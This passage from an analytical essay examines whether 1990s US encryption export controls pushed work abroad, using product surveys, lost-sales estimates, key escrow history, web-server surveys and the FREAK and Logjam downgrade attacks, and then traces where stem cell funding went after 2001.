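These cases show that programmers and companies had workable ways around the controls, and they show in some detail what each one required. They cannot show how much work was done this way. Successful projects left websites, mailing lists and press reports, but work that the controls prevented left few traces. To estimate the amount, researchers had to survey the market and count products and sales.

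## Counts of foreign encryption products and estimates of lost sales

The longest-running count of encryption products came from Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security firm that opposed the export controls. TIS began listing products from around the world in April 1993. Its president, Stephen Walker, had worked for the Defense Department and its agencies, including the NSA, for 22 years. Walker (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the restricted products were "routinely available throughout the world", and that the controls therefore only weakened Americans' own security and handicapped American sellers.

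By December 1997 TIS had listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Researchers at George Washington University and TIS's former research division then updated the foreign part of the list. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries.

Counts of foreign encryption products provide evidence for the foreign-availability test, which American export law applied to civilian goods but not to encryption. A bill before the U.S. Senate in 1999 would have extended the test to encryption by allowing exports of strong products when foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The surveys were not designed to determine whether the export controls had caused those foreign products to exist.

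### How the surveyors found products

Hoffman and colleagues posted a questionnaire to cryptography newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which supplied most of the new entries. The search took three weeks. The questionnaire included an optional question about how many units the maker had sold, but the database did not include sales figures.

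Hoffman and colleagues described the 149 additions as new to the market since December 1997, but some were probably older products that nobody had noticed. Five of the additions came from Seguridata Privada, a Mexican company founded in 1996, and the researchers attributed Mexico's increase to discovering these products.

The Congressional Research Service gives TIS's total for September 1997 as 653 foreign products, so the foreign list grew by only three in the following three months. At that rate, the next 17 months would have added 17 products. The actual increase was almost nine times that, most likely because someone had searched more thoroughly.

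The new search covered only foreign products. Hoffman and colleagues barely updated the American part of the list, although they expected that the number of American products had grown too. Comparing the 805 foreign products with the 963 American ones therefore means comparing a count from May 1999 with one from December 1997.

The surveyors also had an interest in the result. Two of the five worked for Network Associates, which had taken over TIS's research division and was selling PGP through its Swiss arrangement at the time. Americans for Computer Privacy, a campaign group formed by more than 100 companies and associations, including Microsoft, Intel and Sun, paid for part of the work. The survey listed the products by name and anyone could check them, so these interests are not a strong reason to doubt the figure of 805. They are more relevant to the survey's scope, since the sponsors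 paid for a count of foreign products and not of both sides.

At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). Of these, 123 used Triple DES, which applies the American standard three times. Americans had also designed two of the other strong algorithms in the survey, Blowfish and RC5. Much of the foreign industry was therefore turning published American designs into products. Foreigners could also do the underlying research. When the US government invited designs for a successor to DES in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad.

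### Whether the foreign products were any good

Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign and American products were of comparable quality on average. TIS's researchers had bought several of the foreign products over the years and downloaded many more.

The National Research Council examined the same survey in 1996 and was less impressed. TIS then had brochures for more than 800 foreign and American products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products. The council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses from these alone. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" that the vendor supplied.

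A survey that sorted products by algorithm could mislead readers about their strength. One Danish product would have been listed under DES, which it used, but it built the key from eight characters that the user typed. If the user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26^8 possible keys, or about 209 billion. That is fewer than 2^38, which made the product easier to break than the 40-bit encryption that American companies were allowed to export.

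The committee had no reason to think American security products were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer, untrained in cryptography, who took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs. Hoffman and colleagues may well have been right that quality was comparable, but many of the products, both American and foreign, may have offered little protection.

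### American software still led the market

In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA published a joint study of the market for encryption software. They found that American software still dominated world markets and remained the usual choice in countries where strong encryption was not on sale. They found no foreign-made general-purpose program with built-in encryption.

General-purpose programs matter because few people buy encryption for its own sake. People usually buy a word processor, browser or email system and use the encryption if it is already there. Most of the foreign software in the surveys did only encryption, and customers had to find, install and run it separately.

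Both agencies had a stake in the controls, but some of their findings were awkward for the government. According to the Department of Commerce (1996), strong export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the international market's growth. The agencies also conceded that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their products. Customers could not judge the strength of encryption for themselves, so some chose a foreign product labelled DES over an American one that looked weaker, even when the foreign product was less secure than its maker claimed.

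The study probably understated the companies' complaints. Fewer companies responded than the Commerce Department had expected, and several told the National Research Council in confidence that they were afraid to criticise the controls openly, in case officials held it against their next licence application.

The National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls limited what they could sell abroad, and foreign companies had "yet to fill the void". If the work had simply moved abroad, there should have been foreign office software and email systems with strong encryption by 1996, but there were very few.

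But the committee also pointed out that encryption was not widely used in the United States either, where anyone could buy it. Low use abroad was therefore partly due to a lack of interest, and the committee could not separate this from the effect of export controls.

### Brokat and other companies that gained from the controls

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the clearest case of a foreign business that grew because of the American rules. German banks that wanted to serve customers over the internet could get only weak encryption in Netscape and Microsoft browsers. Brokat sold them software that added 128-bit encryption to the customer's session.

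In September 1998, a subcommittee of the President's Export Council that advised the government on encryption exports reported that Brokat, a foreign company, had 250 employees, half of the European internet banking market, and enough American customers to justify a 20-person branch office in the United States. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue. The subcommittee, whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprint, was worried about the other 90%, because a foreign company could use strong encryption to win a customer and then sell that customer its other products. Export controls on encryption could therefore displace work on products they did not cover.

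Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product called WebSecure, which also added strong encryption to American browsers that the export rules had weakened. These products are displacement in the strict sense, because there would have been little reason to write them without the rules.

Many other foreign companies mentioned the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, promised long keys and "no backdoors", and Data Fellows of Finland told customers that its encryption fell outside the American rules because Europeans had developed it. The companies evidently thought these claims would help them sell, but the number of sales they gained is unknown.

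Some of the largest foreign companies would probably have done well without the export controls. Check Point, an Israeli company, had 23% of the world market for firewalls in 1997, and in early 1999 it earned 45% of its revenue in the United States. American competitors could sell encryption of any strength there, so the controls can explain only a small part of Check Point's US sales, perhaps those to multinationals that chose a foreign product so they could use the same one in every office. Data Fellows sold antivirus software as well as encryption, and reported that its sales had doubled every year since 1988.

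The President's Export Council subcommittee believed that the controls had hurt American industry, but it warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the damage. It expected foreign and American products to coexist with or without controls, partly because some governments and companies would always prefer a domestic supplier. Brokat did not keep its lead and became insolvent in 2001, after the internet boom had ended.

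### Estimates of lost sales

Sales revenue seems a better measure than the number of products, because a sale at least implies a user. The National Research Council collected estimates of lost sales from three trade groups: the Software Publishers Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented 13 large companies including IBM and AT&T. In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, added its own estimate.

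| Estimate from | What it covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | American revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
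| Economic Strategy Institute | Losses to the whole US economy, 1998–2002 | $35–96 billion |

The two software associations' estimates for 1993 differ by a factor of about 40 or more, mainly because one counted losses that companies knew about and the other counted revenue that they might lose. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the market that the controls affected to within a factor of 100. The possible figures ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, for specialised security products, to many tens of billions, for every computer and program that might one day include encryption.

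Lost sales are hard to estimate, largely because it is often unclear what counts as one. Suppose a foreign bank asks for bids on a system with strong encryption. An American company might not bid because it expects no licence, or it might offer 40-bit encryption and lose. Both are fairly clear cases. But if a foreign rival wins an open contest, the bank may have cared more about price, and it rarely explains its decision to the losing bidders. If the bank never invites American companies to bid, they may not learn about the sale.

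Estimates of lost sales also depend on how much of each sale is counted. A company that loses an order for a $1 million computer system because of one feature has lost $1 million, even if the feature itself was worth very little. For this reason, the Computer Systems Policy Project's figure for associated systems is ten times its figure for encryption products. The upper end of the systems figure, $60 billion, was 30% of the computer system sales the project expected American companies to make in 2000.

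The Economic Strategy Institute also included losses to companies that did not sell computers. Its total covered lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that businesses would forgo by staying off the internet, and knock-on effects in the rest of the economy. The institute assumed that the policy of early 1998 would remain in force for five years. Erik Olbeter, the main author, called the estimate the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*).

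Metzger (1998), in *Edupage, 21 May 1998*, passed on a news summary that put encryption companies' missed sales at $9 billion over the five years. This is between a tenth and a quarter of the total, depending on whether it belongs to the high or the low estimate. The rest depends on how much businesses would have used the internet if they had trusted it more, which was very hard to predict in 1998.

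The institute also estimated that compulsory key recovery would raise the total from $96 billion to $140 billion, according to a report circulated by McCullagh (1998) in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*. The extra $44 billion comes to nearly $9 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost to consumers at between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The two bodies were not measuring quite the same thing, but the gap gives some idea of how much the estimates depended on the method.

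Even an accurate figure for lost exports would overstate the cost to the country. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, an analysis written for Congress, explains that when a company sells less abroad, its workers and equipment can produce something else. Elwell judged from studies of other trade barriers that the loss to the economy was probably between 5% and 35% of the lost exports. On that basis, $9 billion in missed encryption sales would have cost the economy between about $450 million and $3.2 billion. (The true share may be higher for software. Once a program exists, another copy costs almost nothing to make, so a lost sale frees few workers for other tasks and is nearly all lost profit.)

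American software companies went on to do very well. Microsoft's annual revenue rose from about $15 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $28 billion in fiscal 2002. In 2003 the Department of Commerce expected American companies to keep their lead in the world market for information security products, though it was defending its own rules at the time.

Later earnings do not show that the institute was wrong, because it had forecast a shortfall against what companies would otherwise have earned, and a company can grow quickly and still fall short. The institute had also assumed that the policy would continue, but it changed within months, in September 1998, and again in January 2000. The earnings do count against the more alarming claim that the United States had already lost its lead because of the controls. They do not show whether it would have lost the lead if the controls had stayed.

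### Where companies made encryption products in 2016

If the controls had been the main reason for making encryption products abroad, the foreign share should have fallen after 2000, when American companies could compete freely. A rough check is possible because Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar set out to repeat the 1999 count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They asked readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter for entries, received about 600, and found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub.

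| Date of count | Foreign products | US products | Foreign share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| May 1999 | 805 | not updated | – |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 64% |

The foreign share of encryption products rose. Germany had 112 products, followed by Britain with 54 and Canada with 47. Schneier and colleagues found no difference in advertised strength between foreign and American products, and noted that foreigners had designed both of the US government's most recent encryption standards. Sixteen years after the controls ended, companies and volunteers in dozens of countries were making encryption for reasons unrelated to the controls, as many of their predecessors in the 1990s probably did.

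The controls may have given foreign industries a lasting head start through some companies and people's skills. They probably did not do so through many products, because very few of those in the 1999 survey were still on the list in 2016.

The 1997 and 2016 counts are only roughly comparable because the surveys used different methods and the products had changed. The American count fell by two thirds, but this is not good evidence that Americans were making less encryption. By 2016 encryption was built into ordinary phones, browsers and messaging services, which a list of products captures badly. Schneier and colleagues observe that the United States still made the most encryption products and the most widely used ones.

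Assigning a product to a country had also become harder. The 2016 list classifies OpenSSL as Australian, although an international team maintained it. Some developers hid their locations, and 15 products could not be assigned to any country. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, had moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014, long after the export limits had ended.

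Schneier and colleagues were mainly arguing against a new proposal that governments require a way into encrypted products. A criminal could easily avoid such products by finding a foreign one, and a single good alternative is enough for that. Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that export controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". But the survey showed only that many products were available despite the controls, not how many there would have been without them.

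### What the counts imply about displacement

The number of known foreign products rose through the 1990s, but so did the number of internet users, online shops and computer science graduates in most of those countries. None of the surveys had a comparison group to separate the effect of the controls from this general growth. Foreign antivirus software might have worked as one, since it sold to similar customers without similar export limits.

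American encryption products are a poor comparison because the controls affected them directly, but TIS counted them on the same list as foreign products. In the mid-1990s, TIS told the National Research Council of about 450 foreign products, when the whole list had a little over 800. If the two figures are comparable, more than half the products were foreign then, compared with 41% in December 1997. The number of American products would therefore have grown faster than the number of foreign ones while the controls were in force, the opposite of what we would expect from displacement. However, TIS may have searched more thoroughly for American products in those years.

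A product count also gives every product the same weight. Algeria's only entry in 2016 was a free piece of code for hobbyists' circuit boards, which counted the same as a program with millions of users. Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to how much encryption people used or how much work went into it.

These data therefore do not give a displacement rate. The extra foreign work could be anything from a few products like Brokat's to a large part of the 805 products. The work prevented in the United States is even less certain, because the National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Lost sales do not measure prevented work either. A customer who turned down an American product might have bought a foreign one, bought a weaker American one, or gone without encryption, and only the first choice would have created work abroad.

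The evidence suggests that the rate varied widely between parts of the market. For general-purpose software it was probably well below 100% in 1996, since foreign companies had hardly begun to replace what Americans could not export. In European internet banking it may have been close to 100%, or higher if one includes the other software Brokat sold to customers it had won with encryption.

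## What the encryption controls slowed down

By the mid-1990s, anyone abroad with an internet connection and some technical skill could get strong encryption for free, but few people used it. This gap between availability and use is the best evidence that the export controls had an effect. The officials behind the controls also cared much more about what most people used than about what an expert could get.

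### What the government wanted to prevent

The government first tried to limit encryption research. After academics began publishing on public-key cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. According to Diffie and Landau, officials soon realised that they could still control deployment, meaning which encryption products people used.

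Deployment mattered because of how the NSA intercepted messages. Its equipment had to either record or skip each message within a fraction of a second. An encrypted message stands out if few people use encryption, and the agency can store it and work on it later. Even weak encryption becomes a serious obstacle once many people use it, because the equipment cannot pick out the interesting messages and there are too many to store. Diffie and Landau therefore doubt that the 40-bit limit of 1992 pleased the agency, even though a personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month.

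Free programs such as PGP worried officials less than one might expect. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who took part in the 1990s debates. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told them that the agency would have settled for a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program, because it expected smaller developers to make mistakes it could exploit. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, recalled PGP as "background noise".

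The controls also gave the government leverage. The National Research Council pointed out that any company that wanted to export an encryption product had to approach the government first, which let officials learn in detail what the product could do and influence its design. From 1993 the Clinton administration used this leverage to promote key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key and gives it to the police under a court order.

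### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In April 1993 the administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Its 80-bit keys were much stronger than the ones companies could export, but two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key. The government adopted Clipper for its own sensitive calls in 1994 and hoped companies would follow. Few did. The Congressional Research Service reports that companies objected above all to government agencies holding the keys.

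The administration tried again in 1996, calling its new plan key recovery. A private company, or sometimes the customer's own organisation, could now hold the spare key. Licences to export 56-bit products lasted six months, and the government would renew them only if the exporter was making progress on key recovery.

Eleven companies, including IBM, Apple and RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that October, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is doubtful how many of them sincerely supported key recovery. In September 1997 RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in The New York Times that it was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

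The plan also needed other governments to adopt similar systems, because foreign customers were unlikely to buy a product that only American authorities could unlock. In May 1997 the OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it in October. The administration stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit exports a year later.

Most of the 11 people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought that industry had defeated key escrow by arguing that foreigners would buy from someone else. They gave little weight to PGP, the court cases, or the technical criticisms that Matt Blaze of AT&T published in 1994. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and called the court rulings the "main driver". An earlier study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) emphasised the administration's conflict with Congress. The interviews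 took place more than twenty years after the events, and many interviewees had reputations to defend, so their accounts are not conclusive.

Baker also recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's argument. He thought a company might have been able to sell an escrowed product in Turkey if Turkish authorities held the keys. If he is right, fear of displacement helped end key escrow even though nobody had tested whether displacement would happen.

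### Why Americans got the weaker version

The export limit reached American users because most companies sold one version of each product everywhere. Adding a longer key to a second version cost little, but the National Research Council found that most of the expense came later, from marketing, supporting and maintaining two products, sometimes on dozens of kinds of computer.

Diffie and Landau add that the two versions had to work together, and that selling a stronger one at home showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, so they could not ignore those customers. They might have accepted these drawbacks if Americans had insisted on strong encryption, but few did.

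Netscape made two versions of its browser. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys. The downloadable version was limited to export-grade encryption because people abroad could get it too. Downloading was so much more convenient that the weak version was far more common even among Americans. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not.

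In 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, showed how little protection these products gave. He took eight days to break the 40-bit encryption on a Netscape order form with an invented name and address, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January an MIT undergraduate did it in the same time with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

The rules also discouraged security features they were not supposed to restrict. The login system Kerberos checks users' identities, and products that did only this were easy to export. But Kerberos could also encrypt messages, and it used the same code for both jobs. Most sites that distributed Kerberos removed this code to avoid breaking the rules, which made it harder to check identities with Kerberos. One company told the National Research Council's committee that it had taken all the cryptography out of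 a product, including parts it could have exported. The committee thought small companies were the most likely to leave encryption out entirely, since they had no lawyers to deal with the licensing process.

The FBI, which supported the controls, told the National Research Council's committee in 1995 that they had quite possibly reduced how much encryption Americans bought and slowed its spread. The FBI had little reason to regret this, since it wanted to limit unbreakable encryption at home as well as abroad.

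### What web servers offered around 2000

Surveys of web servers come much closer to measuring use than product counts do. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. A site that offers only export-grade encryption therefore gives every visitor weak protection, even those whose browsers support strong encryption.

In January 2000, the month the general limit on key length ended, more than 40% of secure sites outside the United States offered only weak encryption, according to *most sites ready for ssl progress* by Netcraft, a British company that surveys the web. By then, full-strength encryption had been available for free through SSLeay for more than four years. Later that year Apache Week, a newsletter about the Apache web server, wrote that sites had no excuse for weak encryption, since anyone in the world could get a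 full-strength server, in some cases for free.

Eric Murray, a security specialist, ran a separate survey of more than 8,000 servers in June 2000. About a quarter used only export-grade keys and methods, according to the summary of his talk *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001). In *1024-bit RSA keys in danger of compromise*, Murray (2002) compared the servers' public key lengths in that survey with those in another a year later. Exportable mass-market software could use public keys of at most 512 bits, so a key of that length is a good sign of export-grade software.

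| Date | Survey | What counts as weak | Share of servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1999 | Netcraft | Not capable of strong encryption | 33% |
| January 2000 | Netcraft, outside the US only | Only weak encryption on offer | More than 40% |
| June 2000 | Netcraft | Not capable of strong encryption | 22% |
| June 2000 | Murray | Public key of 512 bits or less | 25% |
| June 2001 | Murray | Public key of 512 bits or less | 17% |

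The share of weak servers fell while the government was relaxing the rules, but it was already falling before January 2000. New software and faster hardware probably contributed too.

Netcraft's *crypto regulations cast long shadow* reports that 15.1% of secure sites in the United States still had short public keys in 2002, compared with 13.5% in Canada, 26.5% in Britain, 31.9% in Spain and 41.1% in France.

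France had restricted encryption at home until shortly before, so its figure partly reflects French law. Canada is the most useful case because American companies generally needed no licence to sell encryption for use there. If the export rules caused the gap, Canada should resemble the United States rather than Britain, and it does. Canada also resembles the United States in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap may also understate the effect of the rules, because they had weakened many products sold in North America too.

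Netcraft suggested that weak encryption lasted because browsers showed the same padlock symbol whatever the key length, so customers did not complain and site owners had little reason to upgrade. A later Netcraft survey found that only about 0.2% of secure sites were still limited to keys shorter than 128 bits.

### How the weak option outlived the rules

Many servers that had moved to strong encryption kept the export-grade option so that old browsers could still connect. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), experts had thought this harmless because modern browsers did not ask for export-grade encryption and people believed that almost no servers still offered it. Breaking a 512-bit key for every connection also seemed too much trouble. In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack, which showed that keeping the option was not harmless.

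In the kind of secure connection FREAK targeted, the browser normally starts by sending the server a list of the encryption methods it supports. The server chooses one and sends its public key. The browser uses that key to encrypt a secret, and both sides derive the session keys from that secret. To comply with the export rules, SSL's designers had added the variant that FREAK exploited, in which the server also sends a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its normal key, and the browser encrypts the secret with the temporary key instead.

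1. An attacker somewhere on the network between the browser and the server changes the browser's list, so that it asks for the export-grade method.
2. A server that still supports the method replies with a signed 512-bit key.
3. The browser did not ask for a weak key and should reject it, but bugs in many browsers made them accept it.
4. The attacker breaks the 512-bit key and recovers the secret. The attacker can then read and alter the traffic, and can forge the final messages that are supposed to reveal any tampering.

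*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that breaking a server's key cost about $100 in rented computing time. The attack worked on Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome until Apple, Microsoft and Google fixed them.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade keys on the day of the announcement, as did 9.6% of the million most popular websites. A week later, the share of trusted servers accepting them had fallen to 6.5%, though the US Senate's website still did. The speed of the drop suggests that hardly anyone needed the old option and that operators had never turned it off.

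A second attack, Logjam, followed the same year. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides agree on a large prime number p and a base g. One side picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each then combines its own secret with the number it received to compute the remainder when g^(ab) is divided by p, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper must find a or b, which is extremely hard if p is large enough. The export version limited p to 512 bits.

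As in FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request so that the server uses the export version. The server signs the numbers it sends but not its choice of method, so the attacker can relabel the reply as normal Diffie-Hellman, and the browser cannot reliably tell the difference. Unlike FREAK, which depended on browser bugs, Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol.

Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime p, and many servers used the same prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common 512-bit primes. They could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, 8.4% were vulnerable, and 92% of those vulnerable sites used one of these two primes.

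In March 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited servers that still accepted a 1995 version of SSL, whose export-grade methods sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. An attacker could use this weakness to break modern connections that relied on the same public key. Adrian reports that 33% of all secure web servers were vulnerable.

These percentages measure how many servers were vulnerable, not how often anyone attacked them. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the third version of SSL in the mid-1990s. That is probably right, but the weakness also depended on careless browser code and on operators leaving an obsolete option switched on for 15 years.

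### Success for a time, or harm for everyone

The United States used export controls against the spread of encryption for fifty years. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but they judge that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years", so on their view it delayed the spread. Supporters of the controls told the National Research Council that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted in the mid-1990s.

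Outsiders cannot tell how valuable that traffic was. The committee noted that major powers used their own practically unbreakable encryption, so restricting exports did little to expose the most important targets. The controls mainly helped the NSA read the messages of people and organisations that relied on ordinary commercial products.

Critics reply that anyone else could read those messages too. The committee heard that intruders broke into a multinational company's customer support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but export restrictions had made this harder because a Chinese company owned the site. The FREAK attack and its successors later extended the risk to people who had never used an export-grade product.

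The harm to commerce seems to have been smaller than critics predicted. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 1999, while weak encryption was still common. The case against the controls therefore rests more on the insecurity they caused than on any online business they prevented.

### Why the government gave way

If the government dropped the controls because they no longer delayed anything, that would support the critics. Diffie and Landau partly support this explanation, since they say the internet and open-source projects made software harder to contain. But they also say that the internet created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore, and that officials feared the Supreme Court would rule against them in Bernstein's case.

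The armed forces had their own reason to want the controls changed. They hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the controls discouraged companies from putting strong encryption in it.

Others stress politics. By the summer of 1999, a House bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was a majority of the 435 members but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. The five committees that handled the bill had also produced conflicting versions. The bill was heading for the House floor when Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced the change in September. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced its power over exports.

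Pressure also came from Europe, where reports about ECHELON, an American and British interception network, led many people to suspect commercial spying, and governments became less willing to follow American policy.

William Reinsch, who ran the controls at the Commerce Department, gave Jarvis and Martin another reason. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he thought it better that they buy an American product than an Israeli or Russian one the government knew nothing about. This is a displacement argument, but it is about future sales and does not imply that the controls had already failed.

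These causes are hard to separate because most of them pushed in the same direction at the same time. The timing of Gore's announcement suggests that Congress was the immediate trigger. The government also kept some restrictions the NSA wanted. The January 2000 rules still restricted many sales to foreign governments, as well as products for protecting national communications networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the main targets of American communications intelligence.

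### Access and wide use

By 1995 the controls had largely failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who went looking for it, but five years later they were probably still one reason why two fifths of foreign secure sites did not offer it. Critics often say both that the controls made no difference, because strong encryption was available everywhere, and that they left the world less secure. Both claims can be true only if the first is about whether people could get strong encryption and the second is about whether they used it.

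The displacement rate can therefore be high for the availability of encryption code and low for its widespread use. Two Australians could replace the missing American encryption library, and in that sense most of the work the rules held back moved abroad. But they could not change people's habit of installing Netscape's and Microsoft's software by default.

The outcome that matters depends on the restriction's purpose. If a single determined user can do the harm, one good foreign product is enough to defeat the restriction. The NSA's equipment had to sort through enormous numbers of ordinary messages, so delaying the point at which most of them were encrypted by default was useful for that purpose.

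## Where stem cell money and scientists went after 2001

The stem cell policy restricted money, and public funders publish what they spend, so its effects are easier to trace than those of the encryption controls. American states eventually spent more on hESC research than the federal government did, but their first grants came more than four years after Bush's speech. Few scientists seem to have left the country.

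### Old lines and second laboratories

The NIH listed 78 stem cell lines as eligible for federal funding, but scientists could obtain only 21 of them. Of the other 57, according to a 2009 Congressional Research Service breakdown by supplier, 16 lines from suppliers in San Diego, Stockholm and Seoul failed to grow into usable cultures. Another 38 belonged to six suppliers that shipped nothing to American researchers, for a mix of scientific, regulatory and legal reasons. The remaining three came from suppliers that could provide only some of their lines. Of the 21 available lines, 11 came from suppliers in Australia, Israel and Sweden, so federally funded American work relied heavily on cells that foreigners had derived before the policy.

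In September 2001 the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, called the lines "diverse" and "robust", according to Agres's *Stepping Up for Stem Cells*. Scientists who used them were less enthusiastic. Every line on the list had grown on a layer of mouse cells, which could pass viruses to the human cells. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, would therefore have applied its rules for animal transplants to any treatment made from the lines. Those rules made treatments harder to develop but did not rule them out.

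The old lines were also awkward to grow. Technicians had to divide the early cultures by hand with a glass needle, while newer lines could be split with enzymes, which took much less skill. *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted* (Gross, 2007) reports that Carol Ware's group at the University of Washington tested 14 of the approved lines. Some tended to develop abnormal chromosomes, and others were so hard to thaw that only one or two cells might survive. A line cost between $2,500 and $6,000. Larry Goldstein of the University of California, San Diego, who kept using an approved line, said that the lines "certainly aren't useless" but that a laboratory would get little done if only its most skilled member could grow them.

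Douglas Kerr's work at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland is one of the few identifiable projects that the policy delayed. Kerr had restored some movement to paralysed rats using nerve cells grown from mouse embryonic stem cells. He wanted to repeat the experiment in pigs with human cells, and then to treat babies with a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The approved lines produced the necessary nerve cells much less efficiently than newer lines, but using a newer line would have cost him federal funding. Kerr did not move abroad; Gross reports that he put the project on hold in 2006 and began looking for private donors.

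Scientists with enough private money could make their own stem cell lines. Doug Melton's group at Harvard announced 17 in 2004, funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, and gave them away. But the 2001 policy did not push this work into private hands, because Melton had started looking for better cells in the late 1990s and the Dickey-Wicker amendment would have barred federal funding for deriving the lines anyway.

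A Boston Globe survey found that laboratories around the world made 128 new stem cell lines between August 2001 and May 2004, 94 of them abroad according to its headline. The same amendment makes this foreign lead poor evidence about the effect of Bush's policy.

Brickley reported in *Universities Segregate Stem Cell Research* that universities in at least six states had or were planning both federally funded research and work on new stem cell lines, so they were affected by the rule that kept the two apart. A second microscope bought to comply with the rule counts as non-federal spending on stem cells, but it adds no research if an identical one sits unused next door. Spending figures therefore overstate how much research the private and state money replaced.

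### What the federal government and private donors spent

Federal officials talked in September 2001 of about $100 million in grants, but NIH director Elias Zerhouni told a Senate subcommittee that the agency spent only about $11 million on human embryonic stem cell research in fiscal year 2002.

| Budget year | NIH spending on hESC research |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | $11 million |
| 2004 | $24 million |
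| 2005 | $40 million |
| 2006 | $38 million |
| 2007 | $74 million |
| 2008 | $88 million |
| 2011 (estimate) | $126 million |

The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2011 estimate comes from Lab Manager's *Latest NIH Report Provides a Snapshot*. Some accounts date the $24 million to 2005. Part of the jump between 2006 and 2007 may reflect only a change in how the NIH assigned grants to categories, which the agency explains in *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories*.

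The start was slow partly because the choice of lines was poor and partly because very few scientists knew how to grow the cells. An NIH task force considered this shortage of expertise an important limit on the field, according to *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards* (2005), a notice offering fellowships to train more scientists. The shortage would have held back spending in the first years under the Clinton guidelines too.

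Private money is much harder to add up. Geron, which had financed the original work in Wisconsin in return for exclusive commercial rights to several cell types, continued its own programme. By 2001 it was doing much of its stem cell work in Scotland, where public funding was generous. Bush's policy cannot have caused that move, because the Scottish work began before the policy. In January 2009 the FDA allowed Geron to begin a trial in patients with spinal cord injuries.

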